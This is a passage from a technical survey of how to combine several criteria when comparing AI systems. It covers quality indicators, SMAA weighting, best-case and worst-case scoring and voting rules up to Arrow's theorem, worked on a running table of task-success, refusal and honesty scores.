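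R2(S) = average over w in W of [ min over s in S of [ maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) ] ].

Lower R2 values are better. In the running table, the ideal point is (0.90, 0.80, 0.85). With the four sets of weights used for the software company, the regulator, the newsroom and the equal average, R2 is 0.100 for C, 0.108 for A, 0.115 for B and 0.237 for D. If a system scores above z on some criterion, the usual formula can count that lead as a shortfall because it uses absolute differences.

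Expected utility is the average, over a distribution of weights, of the best weighted average that S offers. A set gains from variety because different buyers can pick different members. With the same four sets of weights, A, B and C together have an expected utility of 0.749, while C alone has 0.717. For a single system, averaging over weights gives the same result as using the average weights. If all weights are equally likely, that result is the system's equally weighted average, which does not reflect disagreement among buyers. Rank acceptability, the share of weights under which a system takes a given rank, does reflect it.

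Maximum utility loss is the most that any buyer could lose by having to choose from S instead of T:

MUL(S, T) = max over w of [ best weighted average in T − best weighted average in S ].

Suppose a public body has A, B and C on its list of approved systems and has to remove one. If every buyer scores systems by a weighted average, removing B lowers the best score available to any buyer by at most 0.10, compared with at most 0.17 for C and 0.20 for A. B is therefore the safest to remove.

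When each set contains one system, the maximum utility loss equals the additive epsilon indicator, because the buyer who loses most puts all the weight on the criterion with the largest gap. So nobody loses more than 0.30 by receiving B instead of C. With larger sets, the loss can be smaller than epsilon but never larger.

These are utility-based indicators. They measure what a decision maker would gain or lose, so their values have a direct meaning for the buyers they model. Axiomatic indicators are instead designed to meet general requirements, such as compliance with dominance or independence from units. Hypervolume and coverage are usually justified this way.

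The axiomatic approach avoids guessing what buyers want, but the usual axioms constrain only pairs in which one set dominates the other. Very different indicators can therefore satisfy the axioms and still rank every incomparable pair differently. A utility-based indicator rests on an explicit assumption about buyers, and its result holds only for buyers who fit it.

### Measures of spread

Some indicators measure only how widely or evenly a set's members are distributed. Generalised spread compares each member's distance to its nearest neighbour with the average such distance, and adds a term for missing extremes. The s-energy sums a penalty over all pairs of members, and a pair's penalty grows as the two get closer.

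Neither measure reflects how good the members are. Two poor settings can be farther apart than two good ones. Zitzler and colleagues point out that if S is better than T, S's diversity value can be higher than, lower than or equal to T's.

These measures can also mismeasure diversity. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, searched for the sets that score best on each of nine indicators. The best sets for generalised spread were far from even, and their points formed chains because the formula uses only nearest neighbours. The best set for another measure, pure diversity, scored 174,000, but listing the same points in reverse order reduced the score to 129,000.

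### The indicators on one example

The earlier example shows how the choice of indicator affects a comparison. It has two extreme settings, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and four moderate ones, from (1, 4) to (4, 1), with lower scores better on both criteria. In the table below, R2 and expected utility treat all weights as equally likely, and the distances use all six settings as targets. Lower values in the table are better, except for coverage.

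| Indicator | Extreme settings | Moderate settings | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive epsilon | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
| Coverage of the other set | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Dominance move | 4 | 2 | Moderate |
| IGD | 1.41 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| IGD+ | 1.00 | 0.33 | Moderate |
| R2 | 1.25 | 1.08 | Moderate |
| Expected utility, as an average weighted cost | 1.25 | 1.75 | Extreme |
| Maximum utility loss | 0 | 1 | Extreme |

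The last two rows assume that buyers use weighted averages, which favour the extreme settings. R2 also uses a range of weights, but it scores each setting by its worst weighted shortfall, which favours balance. The moderate system has a further advantage under IGD and IGD+ because it supplies four of the six targets. If an evaluator builds the reference set by pooling everyone's settings, developers who publish more settings have more influence on it.

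The next table summarises the indicators. "May tie" means that a dominating set never scores worse but can score the same.

| Indicator | Pareto-compliant | Input besides the scores | Depends on units | Use for single systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Yes, strictly above the reference point | Reference point | No | Product of margins |
| Additive epsilon, two sets | Yes, detects dominance exactly | None | Yes | Largest gap |
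| Additive epsilon, one set | Yes, may tie | Reference set | Yes | Largest gap to any target |
| Coverage | Yes, detects dominance exactly | None | No | Dominance only |
| Dominance move | Yes, detects dominance exactly | None | Yes | Sum of gaps |
| IGD | No | Reference set | Yes | Possible but can mislead |
| IGD+ | Yes, may tie | Reference set | Yes | Average shortfall |
| R2 | Yes, may tie, if no score exceeds the ideal point | Weight distribution and ideal point | Yes | Average worst shortfall |
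| Expected utility | Yes, may tie | Weight distribution | Yes | Weighted average |
| Maximum utility loss | Yes, may tie | Range of weights and comparison set | Yes | Largest gap |
| Spread measures | No | Varies | Usually | None |

### What scoring one set at a time cannot show

The three indicators in the table that detect dominance exactly all take two sets as input. Zitzler and colleagues proved that, with two or more criteria, no finite collection of indicators that score one set at a time is enough to determine, for every pair of sets, whether one is better than the other. This holds whatever rule the evaluator uses to compare the values.

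The proof starts with a line along which one criterion rises as another falls. No point on this line dominates another, so any collection of its points could be a system's operating points. Suppose two different collections, S and T, have the same value on every indicator, and S has at least two points, including a point s that is not in T. S is better than the set containing s alone, because S contains s and at least one other point. Since T has the same indicator values as S, the rule must also rank T above s alone. But no point in T is at least as good as s on every criterion, so this ranking is wrong.

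Every collection therefore needs its own combination of indicator values. By a standard result of set theory, a line has more collections of points than there are finite lists of real numbers, so there are too few combinations.

This argument relies on infinite sets. Real systems have a limited number of settings, so a single number can work in principle. Zitzler and colleagues construct one by interleaving the decimal digits of all the scores, but it is useless in practice because its size doesn't measure how much better one set is than another.

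Another of their theorems matters more for ordinary comparisons of AI systems. It adds the requirement that one system matches or beats another on every criterion exactly when it does so on every indicator. There must then be at least as many indicators as criteria, even if each system has only one score vector. The running table therefore needs at least three indicators per system, and the three original scores are enough.

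Hypervolume illustrates the loss of information. With a reference point of (0, 0, 0), A has a hypervolume of 0.315, B has 0.308 and D has 0.066. A reader cannot tell from these values that B dominates D but A does not.

Some indicators that score one set at a time, such as hypervolume, can still show that the lower-scoring set is not better. An evaluator can also make a stronger claim about fewer pairs by recording each system's lowest and highest score. If S's lowest score is above T's highest, S beats T on every criterion. This test misses both cases of dominance in the running table, because the lowest scores of B and C are 0.55 and 0.60, and neither is above D's highest score of 0.60.

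Combining several weak indicators does not necessarily help. Zitzler and colleagues warn that a set S can do better than a set T on every measure in a collection even though T is the better set. Their warning applies in particular to measures of diversity and some measures of distance.

Indicators that compare two sets avoid these limits but produce more numbers. Four systems require 12 values, and the 2,148 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard would require about 4.6 million. An evaluator could halve the count by using a net margin, where S's lead over T is the negative of T's lead over S. But a positive margin can mean that S is better than T in the dominance sense only if every incomparable pair has a margin of zero, so a net margin that ranks incomparable systems can't also identify dominance.

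Zitzler and colleagues recommend using the epsilon indicator for general comparisons and adding other indicators when the evaluator knows something about the decision maker. Their analysis assumes one run per algorithm, so it does not account for measurement error.

### How much indicators disagree

Tanabe and Ishibuchi used an optimisation program to search for the set of points with the best value of each indicator on each of eight shapes of front with three criteria. They then ranked the nine resulting sets, plus one evenly spaced set, by each indicator. The table gives the rank correlations for sets of 21 points on a front shaped like part of a sphere, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

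| Indicator | Correlation with hypervolume | Correlation with IGD |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| IGD+ | 0.82 | −0.69 |
| R2 | 0.78 | −0.56 |
| Additive epsilon, one set | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| s-energy | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Generalised spread | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pure diversity | −0.42 | 0.20 |

The set with the best IGD came last of the ten under both hypervolume and R2. IGD and IGD+ differ only in whether they penalize exceeding a target, but they ranked the sets in nearly opposite orders. On flat fronts, their rankings were almost identical. The evenly spaced set, which many people would consider ideal, was not the best under any indicator. It ranked second under s-energy, third under IGD, sixth under hypervolume and last under pure diversity.

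All these points lie on the front, so the indicators disagree about which parts of it should have more points, which depends on preference. The design probably exaggerates how often indicators disagree in practice, because every set except the evenly spaced one was the best the search could find for some indicator.

The number of criteria also affects how closely indicators agree. Tanabe and Ishibuchi also tested a modified R2 that approximates hypervolume with less computation. Its correlation with hypervolume was 0.96 with three criteria but only 0.22 with eight, where a faster substitute would be most useful.

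Tanabe and Li compared the output of six search algorithms instead of specially constructed sets. Each algorithm looked for solutions near a target the user had named, and they used 16 indicators to rank the results of 31 runs. On one test problem, four of the six algorithms came first outright under at least one indicator and last under another. For example, g-NSGA-II came first or tied for first under nine indicators and last under the indicator EH, while R-NSGA-II came first under EH and last under five others.

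Much of the disagreement arose because the indicators define "near the target" differently. Some use straight-line distance, and others use the largest shortfall on any criterion. On a curved front with a target better than anything achievable, the two ends can be closest by straight-line distance, even though the largest shortfall is smallest in the middle.

Fourteen of the 16 indicators were designed for users who have named a target, so these results are weaker evidence about comparisons with unknown preferences. The other two, hypervolume and IGD, ranked all six algorithms in the same order. They had disagreed strongly in the earlier study, so two indicators that agree on one group of systems may disagree on another.

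### A framework for utility and fairness

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems*, apply several indicators together. They score each system on how useful its predictions are and on how equally it treats different groups. The framework summarises each system's settings with five numbers between 0 and 1:

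- hypervolume, which combines convergence (closeness to the best possible front) with diversity
- the number of non-dominated settings, divided by the largest number for any system compared
- the share of the system's settings that are non-dominated
- how evenly the non-dominated settings are spaced
- how much of the front's range they span

The second and third numbers measure what the framework calls capacity. The framework has no separate measure of convergence, because the true front is usually unknown. A radar chart plots the five numbers on axes around a centre, and the area of the shape they form, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is an overall score.

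Özbulak and colleagues tested the framework on two systems for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, using 3,300 retinal maps from equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients. Each system was trained to produce 25 smaller networks with different balances between accuracy and fairness. The criteria were accuracy and the differences in error rates by race and by gender.

| Measure | System 1 | System 2 |
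|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Relative number of non-dominated settings | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Share of settings that are non-dominated | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Evenness | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Range | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Area of the chart | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Özbulak and colleagues concluded that System 2 was better suited to tuning the trade-off. But its lead in area comes almost entirely from having more non-dominated settings, which does not necessarily mean the settings are better. System 1 has the larger hypervolume, so System 2 cannot be the better set in terms of dominance, and Özbulak and colleagues call hypervolume the more reliable measure.

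The chart's area is an especially poor guide when one system has only a single setting. In one of their simulations, such a system had a larger hypervolume than a system with eight non-dominated settings (0.24 against 0.09) but a smaller area (0.03 against 0.12), because a single setting has no evenness or range and so scores zero on those axes. The areas would be the same even if the single setting dominated all eight of the other system's settings.

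The order of the axes also affects the area, because the formula multiplies values on neighbouring axes. In another simulation, two single-setting systems had hypervolumes of 0.35 and 0.03 and areas of 0.26 and 0.20. If the hypervolume axis were between the two diversity axes, both areas would be 0.20.

The evenness measure seems to have another problem in the first version of the paper. Its formula gives the highest value when every setting has the same number of close neighbours, which indicates even spacing. But Özbulak and colleagues describe lower values as more even and subtract the result from 1, so the chart may favour uneven spacing.

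In the journal version, published in December 2025, Özbulak and colleagues extend the tests to three medical-imaging data sets and caution readers to treat such analyses as explorations that depend on assumptions. Evaluators can follow that advice by publishing the five measures separately and leaving out the area.

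## Ranking over all possible weights

An evaluator who cannot justify one set of weights can consider all of them and report how each system's rank changes. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which dates from 1998, does this by treating the weights as random. A program draws a set of weights, ranks the systems by their weighted averages, and repeats this thousands of times. It then counts how often each system took each rank.

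### SMAA on the running table

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) define the two main results in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*. The rank acceptability index bʳ(x) is the share of weightings in which system x takes rank r. The pairwise winning index p(x, y) is the share in which x has a higher weighted average than y. If nobody has stated preferences, analysts usually assume a uniform distribution, which makes every set of weights equally likely.

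With three criteria, every set of weights is a point in a triangle. At each corner, a different criterion has all the weight. The table below shows the winner at evenly spaced points in this triangle. Refusal gets the weight that remains after task success and honesty.

| Honesty weight | Task weight 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | | | | | |
| 0.8 | C | C | | | | |
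| 0.6 | C | C | A | | | |
| 0.4 | C | C | A | A | | |
| 0.2 | B | B | B | A | A | |
| 0 | B | B | B | A and B tie | A | A |

The three regions meet where task success and refusal each have a weight of 0.375 and honesty has 0.25, which gives A, B and C the same score of 0.70. Under a uniform distribution over the weights, a system's share of first places is its region's share of the triangle's area. C comes first for 40.6% of weightings, A for 35.0% and B for 24.4%. D has no region because B and C dominate it.

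Here are the acceptabilities for all four ranks.

| System | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.0% | 30.0% | 31.3% | 3.7% |
| B | 24.4% | 35.0% | 40.6% | 0% |
| C | 40.6% | 35.0% | 24.4% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 96.3% |

C beats A in 60% of weightings and B in 56%, but it ranks first overall in fewer than half. A beats B in 60%. We can calculate these percentages exactly for three criteria, but with more criteria we usually have to estimate them from random draws, as with hypervolume.

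A system's central weight vector is the average of all the weight vectors that rank it first. Its weights on task success, refusal and honesty are (0.59, 0.16, 0.24) for A, (0.25, 0.64, 0.12) for B and (0.16, 0.30, 0.54) for C. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) explains that decision makers can use this vector to learn which weights favour a system instead of setting weights in advance. For example, a buyer who would put nearly two thirds of the weight on refusal can see that B is the typical choice for someone with similar preferences.

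SMAA can also draw the scores at random to account for measurement error. The confidence factor is then the probability that a system comes first at its own central weights. If each score in the running table came from 200 test items, B's confidence factor would be about 96%.

### What a uniform distribution assumes

A uniform distribution is an assumption about which buyers are common, even though it favours no criterion. There are also several reasonable ways to spread the weights evenly. The next table shows how often each system comes first under four of them.

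| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the triangle | 35.0% | 24.4% | 40.6% |
| Each weight drawn separately between 0 and 1 | 34.5% | 20.4% | 45.1% |
| Uniform, with refusal rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 | 23.1% | 41.5% | 35.4% |
| Uniform, with an identical second refusal test | 17.1% | 46.5% | 36.3% |

Campello and colleagues used the second method in their study. Scaling separately drawn weights to sum to one makes nearly equal weights more common than extreme ones, which helps C, the winner under equal weights. Drawing weights uniformly requires a different procedure, such as cutting a stick of length 1 at two random points and using the three lengths as weights.

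Rescaling has a larger effect. Measuring refusal from 0.5 instead of 0 doubles its influence, as in the earlier example of fixed anchors, and moves B from last of the three to first. The systems are the same, but each set of weights now describes different preferences. A buyer who weighted the criteria equally on the old scale needs weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the new one to express the same preferences. The rescaled analysis therefore treats a different group of buyers as typical.

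A duplicated test works in a similar way, since refusal now gets the sum of two random weights. Each system's new share is its old share multiplied by three times the refusal weight in its central weight vector. For B, that is 24.4% × 3 × 0.64, or about 46.5% when calculated from unrounded values.

Uniformly drawn weights are also less likely to let one criterion dominate as the list of criteria grows. With three criteria, one of them gets more than half the weight in 75% of draws. With seven criteria this happens in 11%, and with thirteen in 0.3%. An evaluator who draws uniform weights over thirteen criteria is therefore assuming that almost no buyer has one overriding concern. Systems that excel on a single criterion will rarely come first, and the ranking will look stable partly for this reason.

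*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) applied random weights to the individual questions of four benchmarks. With about 1,200 questions, uniform random weights can hardly change a model's accuracy. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. Reweightings based on which questions models tend to pass or fail together had larger effects, moving some models by as many as five places out of 14. A ranking's stability under uniform random weights is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable under the weights of real users, who may care about a whole cluster of related questions.

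### Narrowing the weights

Partial knowledge of preferences can make the result much more informative. The simplest kind is knowing the criteria's order of importance. If we keep only the weights that match a given order, the systems in the running table rank first for the following shares of those weights.

| Order of importance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, refusal, honesty | 83.7% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
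| Task success, honesty, refusal | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Refusal, task success, honesty | 0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| Refusal, honesty, task success | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Honesty, task success, refusal | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Honesty, refusal, task success | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A table like this suits an evaluator who writes for unknown readers, because each reader can find their own order of criteria. In four of the six rows, one system comes first in more than 80% of cases. For a buyer who ranks refusal first and task success last, the choice between B and C depends on whether honesty gets more than a quarter of the weight.

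The last row needs no assumption about how likely different weights are. In *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions*, Angilella, Catalfo and colleagues (2018) call a preference for one option over another necessary if it holds for every set of weights compatible with what is known, and possible if it holds for at least one.

To check for a necessary preference, we only have to test the extreme weightings, because a weighted average changes linearly with the weights. If the criteria, from most to least important, are honesty, refusal and task success, there are three extreme weightings: all the weight on honesty, half each on honesty and refusal, and a third on each criterion.

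| System | Honesty only | Honesty and refusal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.717 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

C leads in every column, and every set of weights that fits the order is a mixture of these weightings, so C leads under all of them. Without any information about the weights, one system is necessarily preferred to another only if it Pareto-dominates the other.

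A decision maker can also narrow the weights by comparing systems they know well. Someone who prefers A to B rules out 40% of the triangle. A ranks first for 58.3% of the remaining weights and C for 41.7%. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe a linear program that checks whether several such preferences are consistent. It maximizes ε over all possible weights, subject to each preferred system leading by at least ε. If the largest ε is not positive, no weights fit all the preferences, and the decision maker has to withdraw one. For example, no weights fit a preference for D over B.

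Even consistent answers usually leave many weights possible. Arcidiacono and colleagues propose replacing the uniform distribution over these weights with one based on the answers. Their method first finds a reference set of weights, then gives other weights less probability the farther they are from it. This is useful when the evaluator has someone to ask. For an anonymous audience, the evaluator would first need to know whose answers to use.

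### Each system's best case

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting avoids assumptions about how common different weights are by letting each system use the weights that suit it best. For system x, it solves this linear program:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d
subject to w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_d y_d ≤ 1 for every system y, with all weights at least 0.

The weights do not have to sum to one here, because capping every system's score at 1 fixes their scale. A system's result is its weighted average as a share of the best system's, under the weights that make that share largest.

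A, B and C all score 1 in the running table. A can reach this score with all the weight on task success, B with all of it on refusal and C with all of it on honesty. D scores 0.77, which it reaches with 60% of the weight on task success and 40% on refusal. With those weights, D averages 0.57, while A and B both average 0.74.

This is useful for identifying systems that do not lead under any weights. D's developer cannot blame the choice of weights, since even the most favourable ones leave D 23% behind the leading system. But the method cannot separate systems that each lead under some weights. A and B each score 1 under different weights, so their tie does not mean that anyone would consider them equally good.

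Changing a scale's units has no effect, because the weights adjust to compensate, but moving its zero can change the scores. For example, measuring refusal from 0.5 lowers D's score from 0.77 to 0.69.

Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) used this method in *The Token Efficiency Index* to compare how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI. Their index has three measures: how often an organisation's tools reuse stored input, how many times they read each piece of stored input, and how much of the usage goes to expensive models. Seven organisations tied at the maximum score, several with nearly all their weight on one measure. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking under equal weights, and one organisation fell from eighth under equal weights to 32nd.

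To fix this, they compared each organisation with 15 randomly chosen peers, solved the linear program, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. An organisation can now score above 1, because its strongest rival is often missing from the comparison. This separates organisations that used to tie at the maximum and makes every score less dependent on a single unusual rival. The correlation with equal weights rose to 0.54, and the organisation that had fallen to 32nd returned to eighth. However, organisations can still ignore their weak measures. On the published scale, which stops at 100, 36 of the 39 score above 90.

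Setting a minimum weight for each criterion addresses that problem. If every criterion in the running table must get at least 20% of the weight, D's score drops to 0.70, while A, B and C still score 1. With a minimum above 25%, B can no longer come first, because it beats C only when honesty gets less than a quarter of the weight. Above about 32%, neither can A. Choosing the minimum is therefore another judgement about which buyers' preferences to count.

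### Each system's worst case

The opposite approach, minimax regret, is to judge each system by the buyer it serves worst. A buyer's regret is the weighted score they lose by receiving that system instead of their favourite. A system's largest possible regret is the maximum utility loss described earlier, measured here against all the systems in the comparison. The system with the smallest such loss ranks first.

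In the running table, A, B and C tie at 0.30 and D gets 0.65, the same values as under the one-set epsilon indicator. The buyer who loses most with A cares only about refusal, with B only about honesty, and with C only about task success.

Minimax regret makes sense for an organisation that has to buy one system for people with different priorities and wants to avoid serving any of them very badly. It is a poor guide to what most of them would prefer, because one extreme weighting can decide the result. If we again require at least 20% of the weight on each criterion, the largest regret is 0.11 for both A and C and 0.14 for B.

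Knowing something about preferences can break the tie more clearly. If refusal counts for at least as much as task success, as the opinion polls discussed earlier might suggest, C's largest regret is only 0.10, while A's and B's stay at 0.30. C is a close second for buyers who care only about refusal, and its weakness on task success matters less.

Minimax regret is as sensitive to scale as a uniform distribution over weights. If we measure refusal on a scale from 0.5 to 1, A's largest regret doubles to 0.60 and A drops out of the tie. Minimax regret also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a new system enters with scores of (1.00, 0.20, 0.20), a buyer who cares only about task success now loses 0.40 by receiving C. The largest regrets of A and B stay at 0.30, so C falls behind both, even though none of the three systems' scores has changed.

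### How real AI rankings respond to new weights

The clearest published example of a stable winner concerns language models that act as safety judges. Such a judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then labels the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured three faults in these judges, and lower values are better for all of them:

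- Rewording: how much more often verdicts change after a rewording that keeps the policy's meaning than when the same prompt is run again.
- Wrong direction: the share of changed verdicts that become stricter when the policy becomes more lenient.
- Clear cases: the share of all verdict changes that occur on unambiguous cases after a rewording that keeps the policy's meaning.

| Judge | Rewording | Wrong direction | Clear cases |
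|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.6% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.6% to 26.6% | 0% | 29% |

Weng and colleagues combined the three faults using weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then checked the ranking with 2,000 sets of weights drawn uniformly at random. GPT-5.4-mini came first in essentially every draw. Either Gemini-3-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2 came last, depending on how the analysis treated answers that a program could not read.

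GPT-5.4-mini is slightly worse than the other systems on the second fault, so Weng and colleagues are not quite right to attribute its stable first place to having the lowest value on all three. On the published figures, it loses first place in about 1.4% of weightings, all of which put more than three quarters of the weight on the second fault.

The scale of the columns affects this ranking too. Values in the second column differ by less than one percentage point, so even a large weight on it has little effect. If we apply min-max scaling to all three columns before drawing the weights, GPT-5.4-mini comes first in only about 40% to 52% of cases. This scaling would be hard to defend, since the whole difference in the second column comes from one verdict out of 123. Still, GPT-5.4-mini's near-certain first place depends on not scaling up that difference.

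Changing the test had more effect than changing the weights. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest rewording fault under the first policy but the largest under a second policy Weng and colleagues tried. Random weights can't reveal this kind of instability because they only recombine the scores already in the table.

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested how far eight models switch from reporting experts' views to stating a view of their own when a prompt asks them to. They scored each model with a weighted average of three measures, multiplied by a factor for consistency. When they changed the weights or removed the factor, the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom. The order of the top three depends on the scoring rule, and their confidence intervals overlap, so Liu and Ren do not claim a winner.

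If we draw the three weights uniformly and keep the consistency factor, DeepSeek-V3.2 comes first in about 69% of cases and Gemma-3-27B in the other 31%. At the bottom, Qwen3-Next-80B is seventh under every combined rule that Liu and Ren tried, but those rules never gave more than 40% of the weight to the measure of change in an answer's overall meaning. If only that measure counted, Qwen3-Next-80B would be second.

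*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger changes in rank. It tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them under three weighting schemes. Gemini-3-Pro came first under a general scheme, which gives 40% of the weight to language and 20% to reasoning, but twelfth under a scheme that gives half of the weight to reasoning and mathematics and a fifth to agent tasks. On average, a model's best and worst ranks across the schemes were 11.4 places apart. The same comparison on two older benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE, gave averages between 3.8 and 6.1.

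Fang and colleagues conclude that the abilities they measure are more independent of one another than those in the older benchmarks. They checked whether the movement came from testing each model on only a sample of the questions. Using all the questions for 50 of the models reduced the average movement only to 10.8, so sampling explains little of it.

But the number of places exaggerates how much a buyer stands to lose. Many of the 304 models have nearly equal scores, so a small change can move a model past several others, and twelfth place is still in the top 4%. The full range of ranks a model could take may also be wider than three schemes can show. The weighted score a buyer would lose by choosing the wrong model would be more informative than the number of places.

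Campello and colleagues applied SMAA to rankings of countries rather than AI systems. The Global AI Index, published by the news organisation Tortoise Media, scores 62 countries on seven criteria, with weights from 0.04 for government strategy to 0.26 for research. In the 2023 edition, moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea swap places.

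They drew random weights and ranked each country above those it beat in more than half of the draws. They used another voting rule to resolve cycles, like the one among A, B and C under the epsilon indicator. The United States, China and Singapore kept the first three places. The United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, while Germany rose from eighth to fifth. Across all 62 countries, about 30% of pairs changed order compared with the published index.

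Campello and colleagues call the positions of the United States and China robust because those positions do not depend on the weights. The new ranking alone supports only a weaker claim, since a country can rank above another by beating it in just over half of the draws. Their ranking was closer than the published index to the rankings from individual draws, as expected, because they built it from those draws. Someone who agrees with Tortoise that research matters most has no reason to prefer the new ranking, since most of the random weightings do not give research the most weight.

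## Treating each criterion as a voter

Instead of setting weights and scales, an evaluator can treat each criterion as a voter. The evaluator ranks the systems from best to worst on each criterion, and a voting rule combines these rankings into one. The rule uses only the order of the systems, so criteria such as refusal and honesty don't need a common scale. Such rules come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

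These are the votes in the running table.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | A | B | C | D |
| Refusal | B | C | D | A |
| Honesty | C | A | B | D |

### Majority voting can go in a circle

Pairwise majority voting ranks one system above another if more criteria favour it. A beats B on task success and honesty, B beats C on task success and refusal, and C beats A on refusal and honesty. All three beat D. The vote therefore ranks D last but produces no winner, because A, B and C each lose to one of the others.

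The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The additive epsilon indicator also produced a cycle among A, B and C, but in the opposite direction, because it measures the largest gap between two systems, while majority voting counts the criteria on which each system leads.

With only two criteria, such as one safety score and one capability score, majority voting adds nothing to Pareto dominance, because the vote is tied whenever each of two systems leads on one criterion.

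### The Borda count and mean win rate

The Borda count avoids cycles by adding up points across criteria. On each criterion, a system gets one point for every other system it beats. B gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, C gets 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, A gets 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 and D gets 1.

Many leaderboards instead use the mean win rate, which is the chance that a system beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen criterion. Here each system faces three rivals on three criteria, which makes nine contests. B and C each have a win rate of 6/9, A has 5/9 and D has 1/9. These are the Borda points divided by nine. Because the divisor is the same for every system, the two rules give the same order whenever every system has a score on every criterion and there are no ties.

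Without D, the three leading systems would tie, as they did under COPA, and a different weak system would break the tie differently. If we replace D with a system F that scores (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), F beats only B, and only on honesty, so A and C get 6 points and B gets 5. Replacing one dominated system with another has reversed the order of A and B, much as adding D did under min-max scaling.

A developer could exploit this by entering a weak system of the right kind. They could also change the votes by training a model for a particular test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) draws on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with three or more alternatives, voters can manipulate broad classes of voting rules by misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not establish how difficult the manipulation is, and some rules are much harder to manipulate than others.

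### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this kind. With at least three systems and two criteria, no rule can meet all five of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains for people's preferences:

- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the systems, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
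- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one system above another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always gets its way when it prefers one system to another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two systems depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

The running table is enough to prove a simpler version, for rules that treat all criteria alike and all systems alike. Under independence, such a rule can depend only on how many criteria favour each system in a pair, so it must treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the system favoured by two criteria ranks higher, A, B and C form a cycle. If the system favoured by one criterion ranks higher, they form the reverse cycle. If a two-to-one split is a tie, then B ties with A and A ties with D, so B should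 tie with D, but weak Pareto puts B ahead because every criterion ranks B above D.

Arrow's own theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that give some criteria more influence than others. The next table shows which condition each approach gives up.

| Approach | Condition it gives up | Effect in the running table |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering | A, B and C form a cycle |
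| Pareto dominance | Social ordering | Four of the six pairs have no order |
| Borda count or mean win rate | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Replacing D with F reverses A and B |
| Strict order of priority | Non-dictatorship | With refusal on top, D ranks above A |
| Majority voting on restricted rankings | Unrestricted domain | The rankings do not qualify |

### Why averages fall outside the theorem

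Arrow's theorem applies to rules that take only rankings as input, but an average also uses the sizes of the scores. If A's task success fell from 0.90 to 0.75, no criterion's ranking would change, so any voting rule based on rankings would give the same result. A's equally weighted average would fall from 0.70 to 0.65, below B's 0.68. If the scales and weights are fixed in advance, the order of A and B still depends only on their own scores, so averages satisfy independence in the sense used in earlier sections.

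In return, an evaluator who averages the scores must assume that differences on one criterion are comparable with differences on another, so that a gain of 0.10 on refusal is worth some fixed gain on honesty. The levels need not be comparable, because adding, say, 0.10 to every system's honesty score would not change the order of the averages. The cautious buyer, who judges each system by its worst score, does need comparable levels, because judging this way means deciding whether 0.50 on refusal is worse than 0.55 on honesty.

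Economists have had the same discussion about comparing one person's well-being with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider using more information than separate rankings the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen similarly took the theorem to show that rankings alone provide too little information for good social choices.

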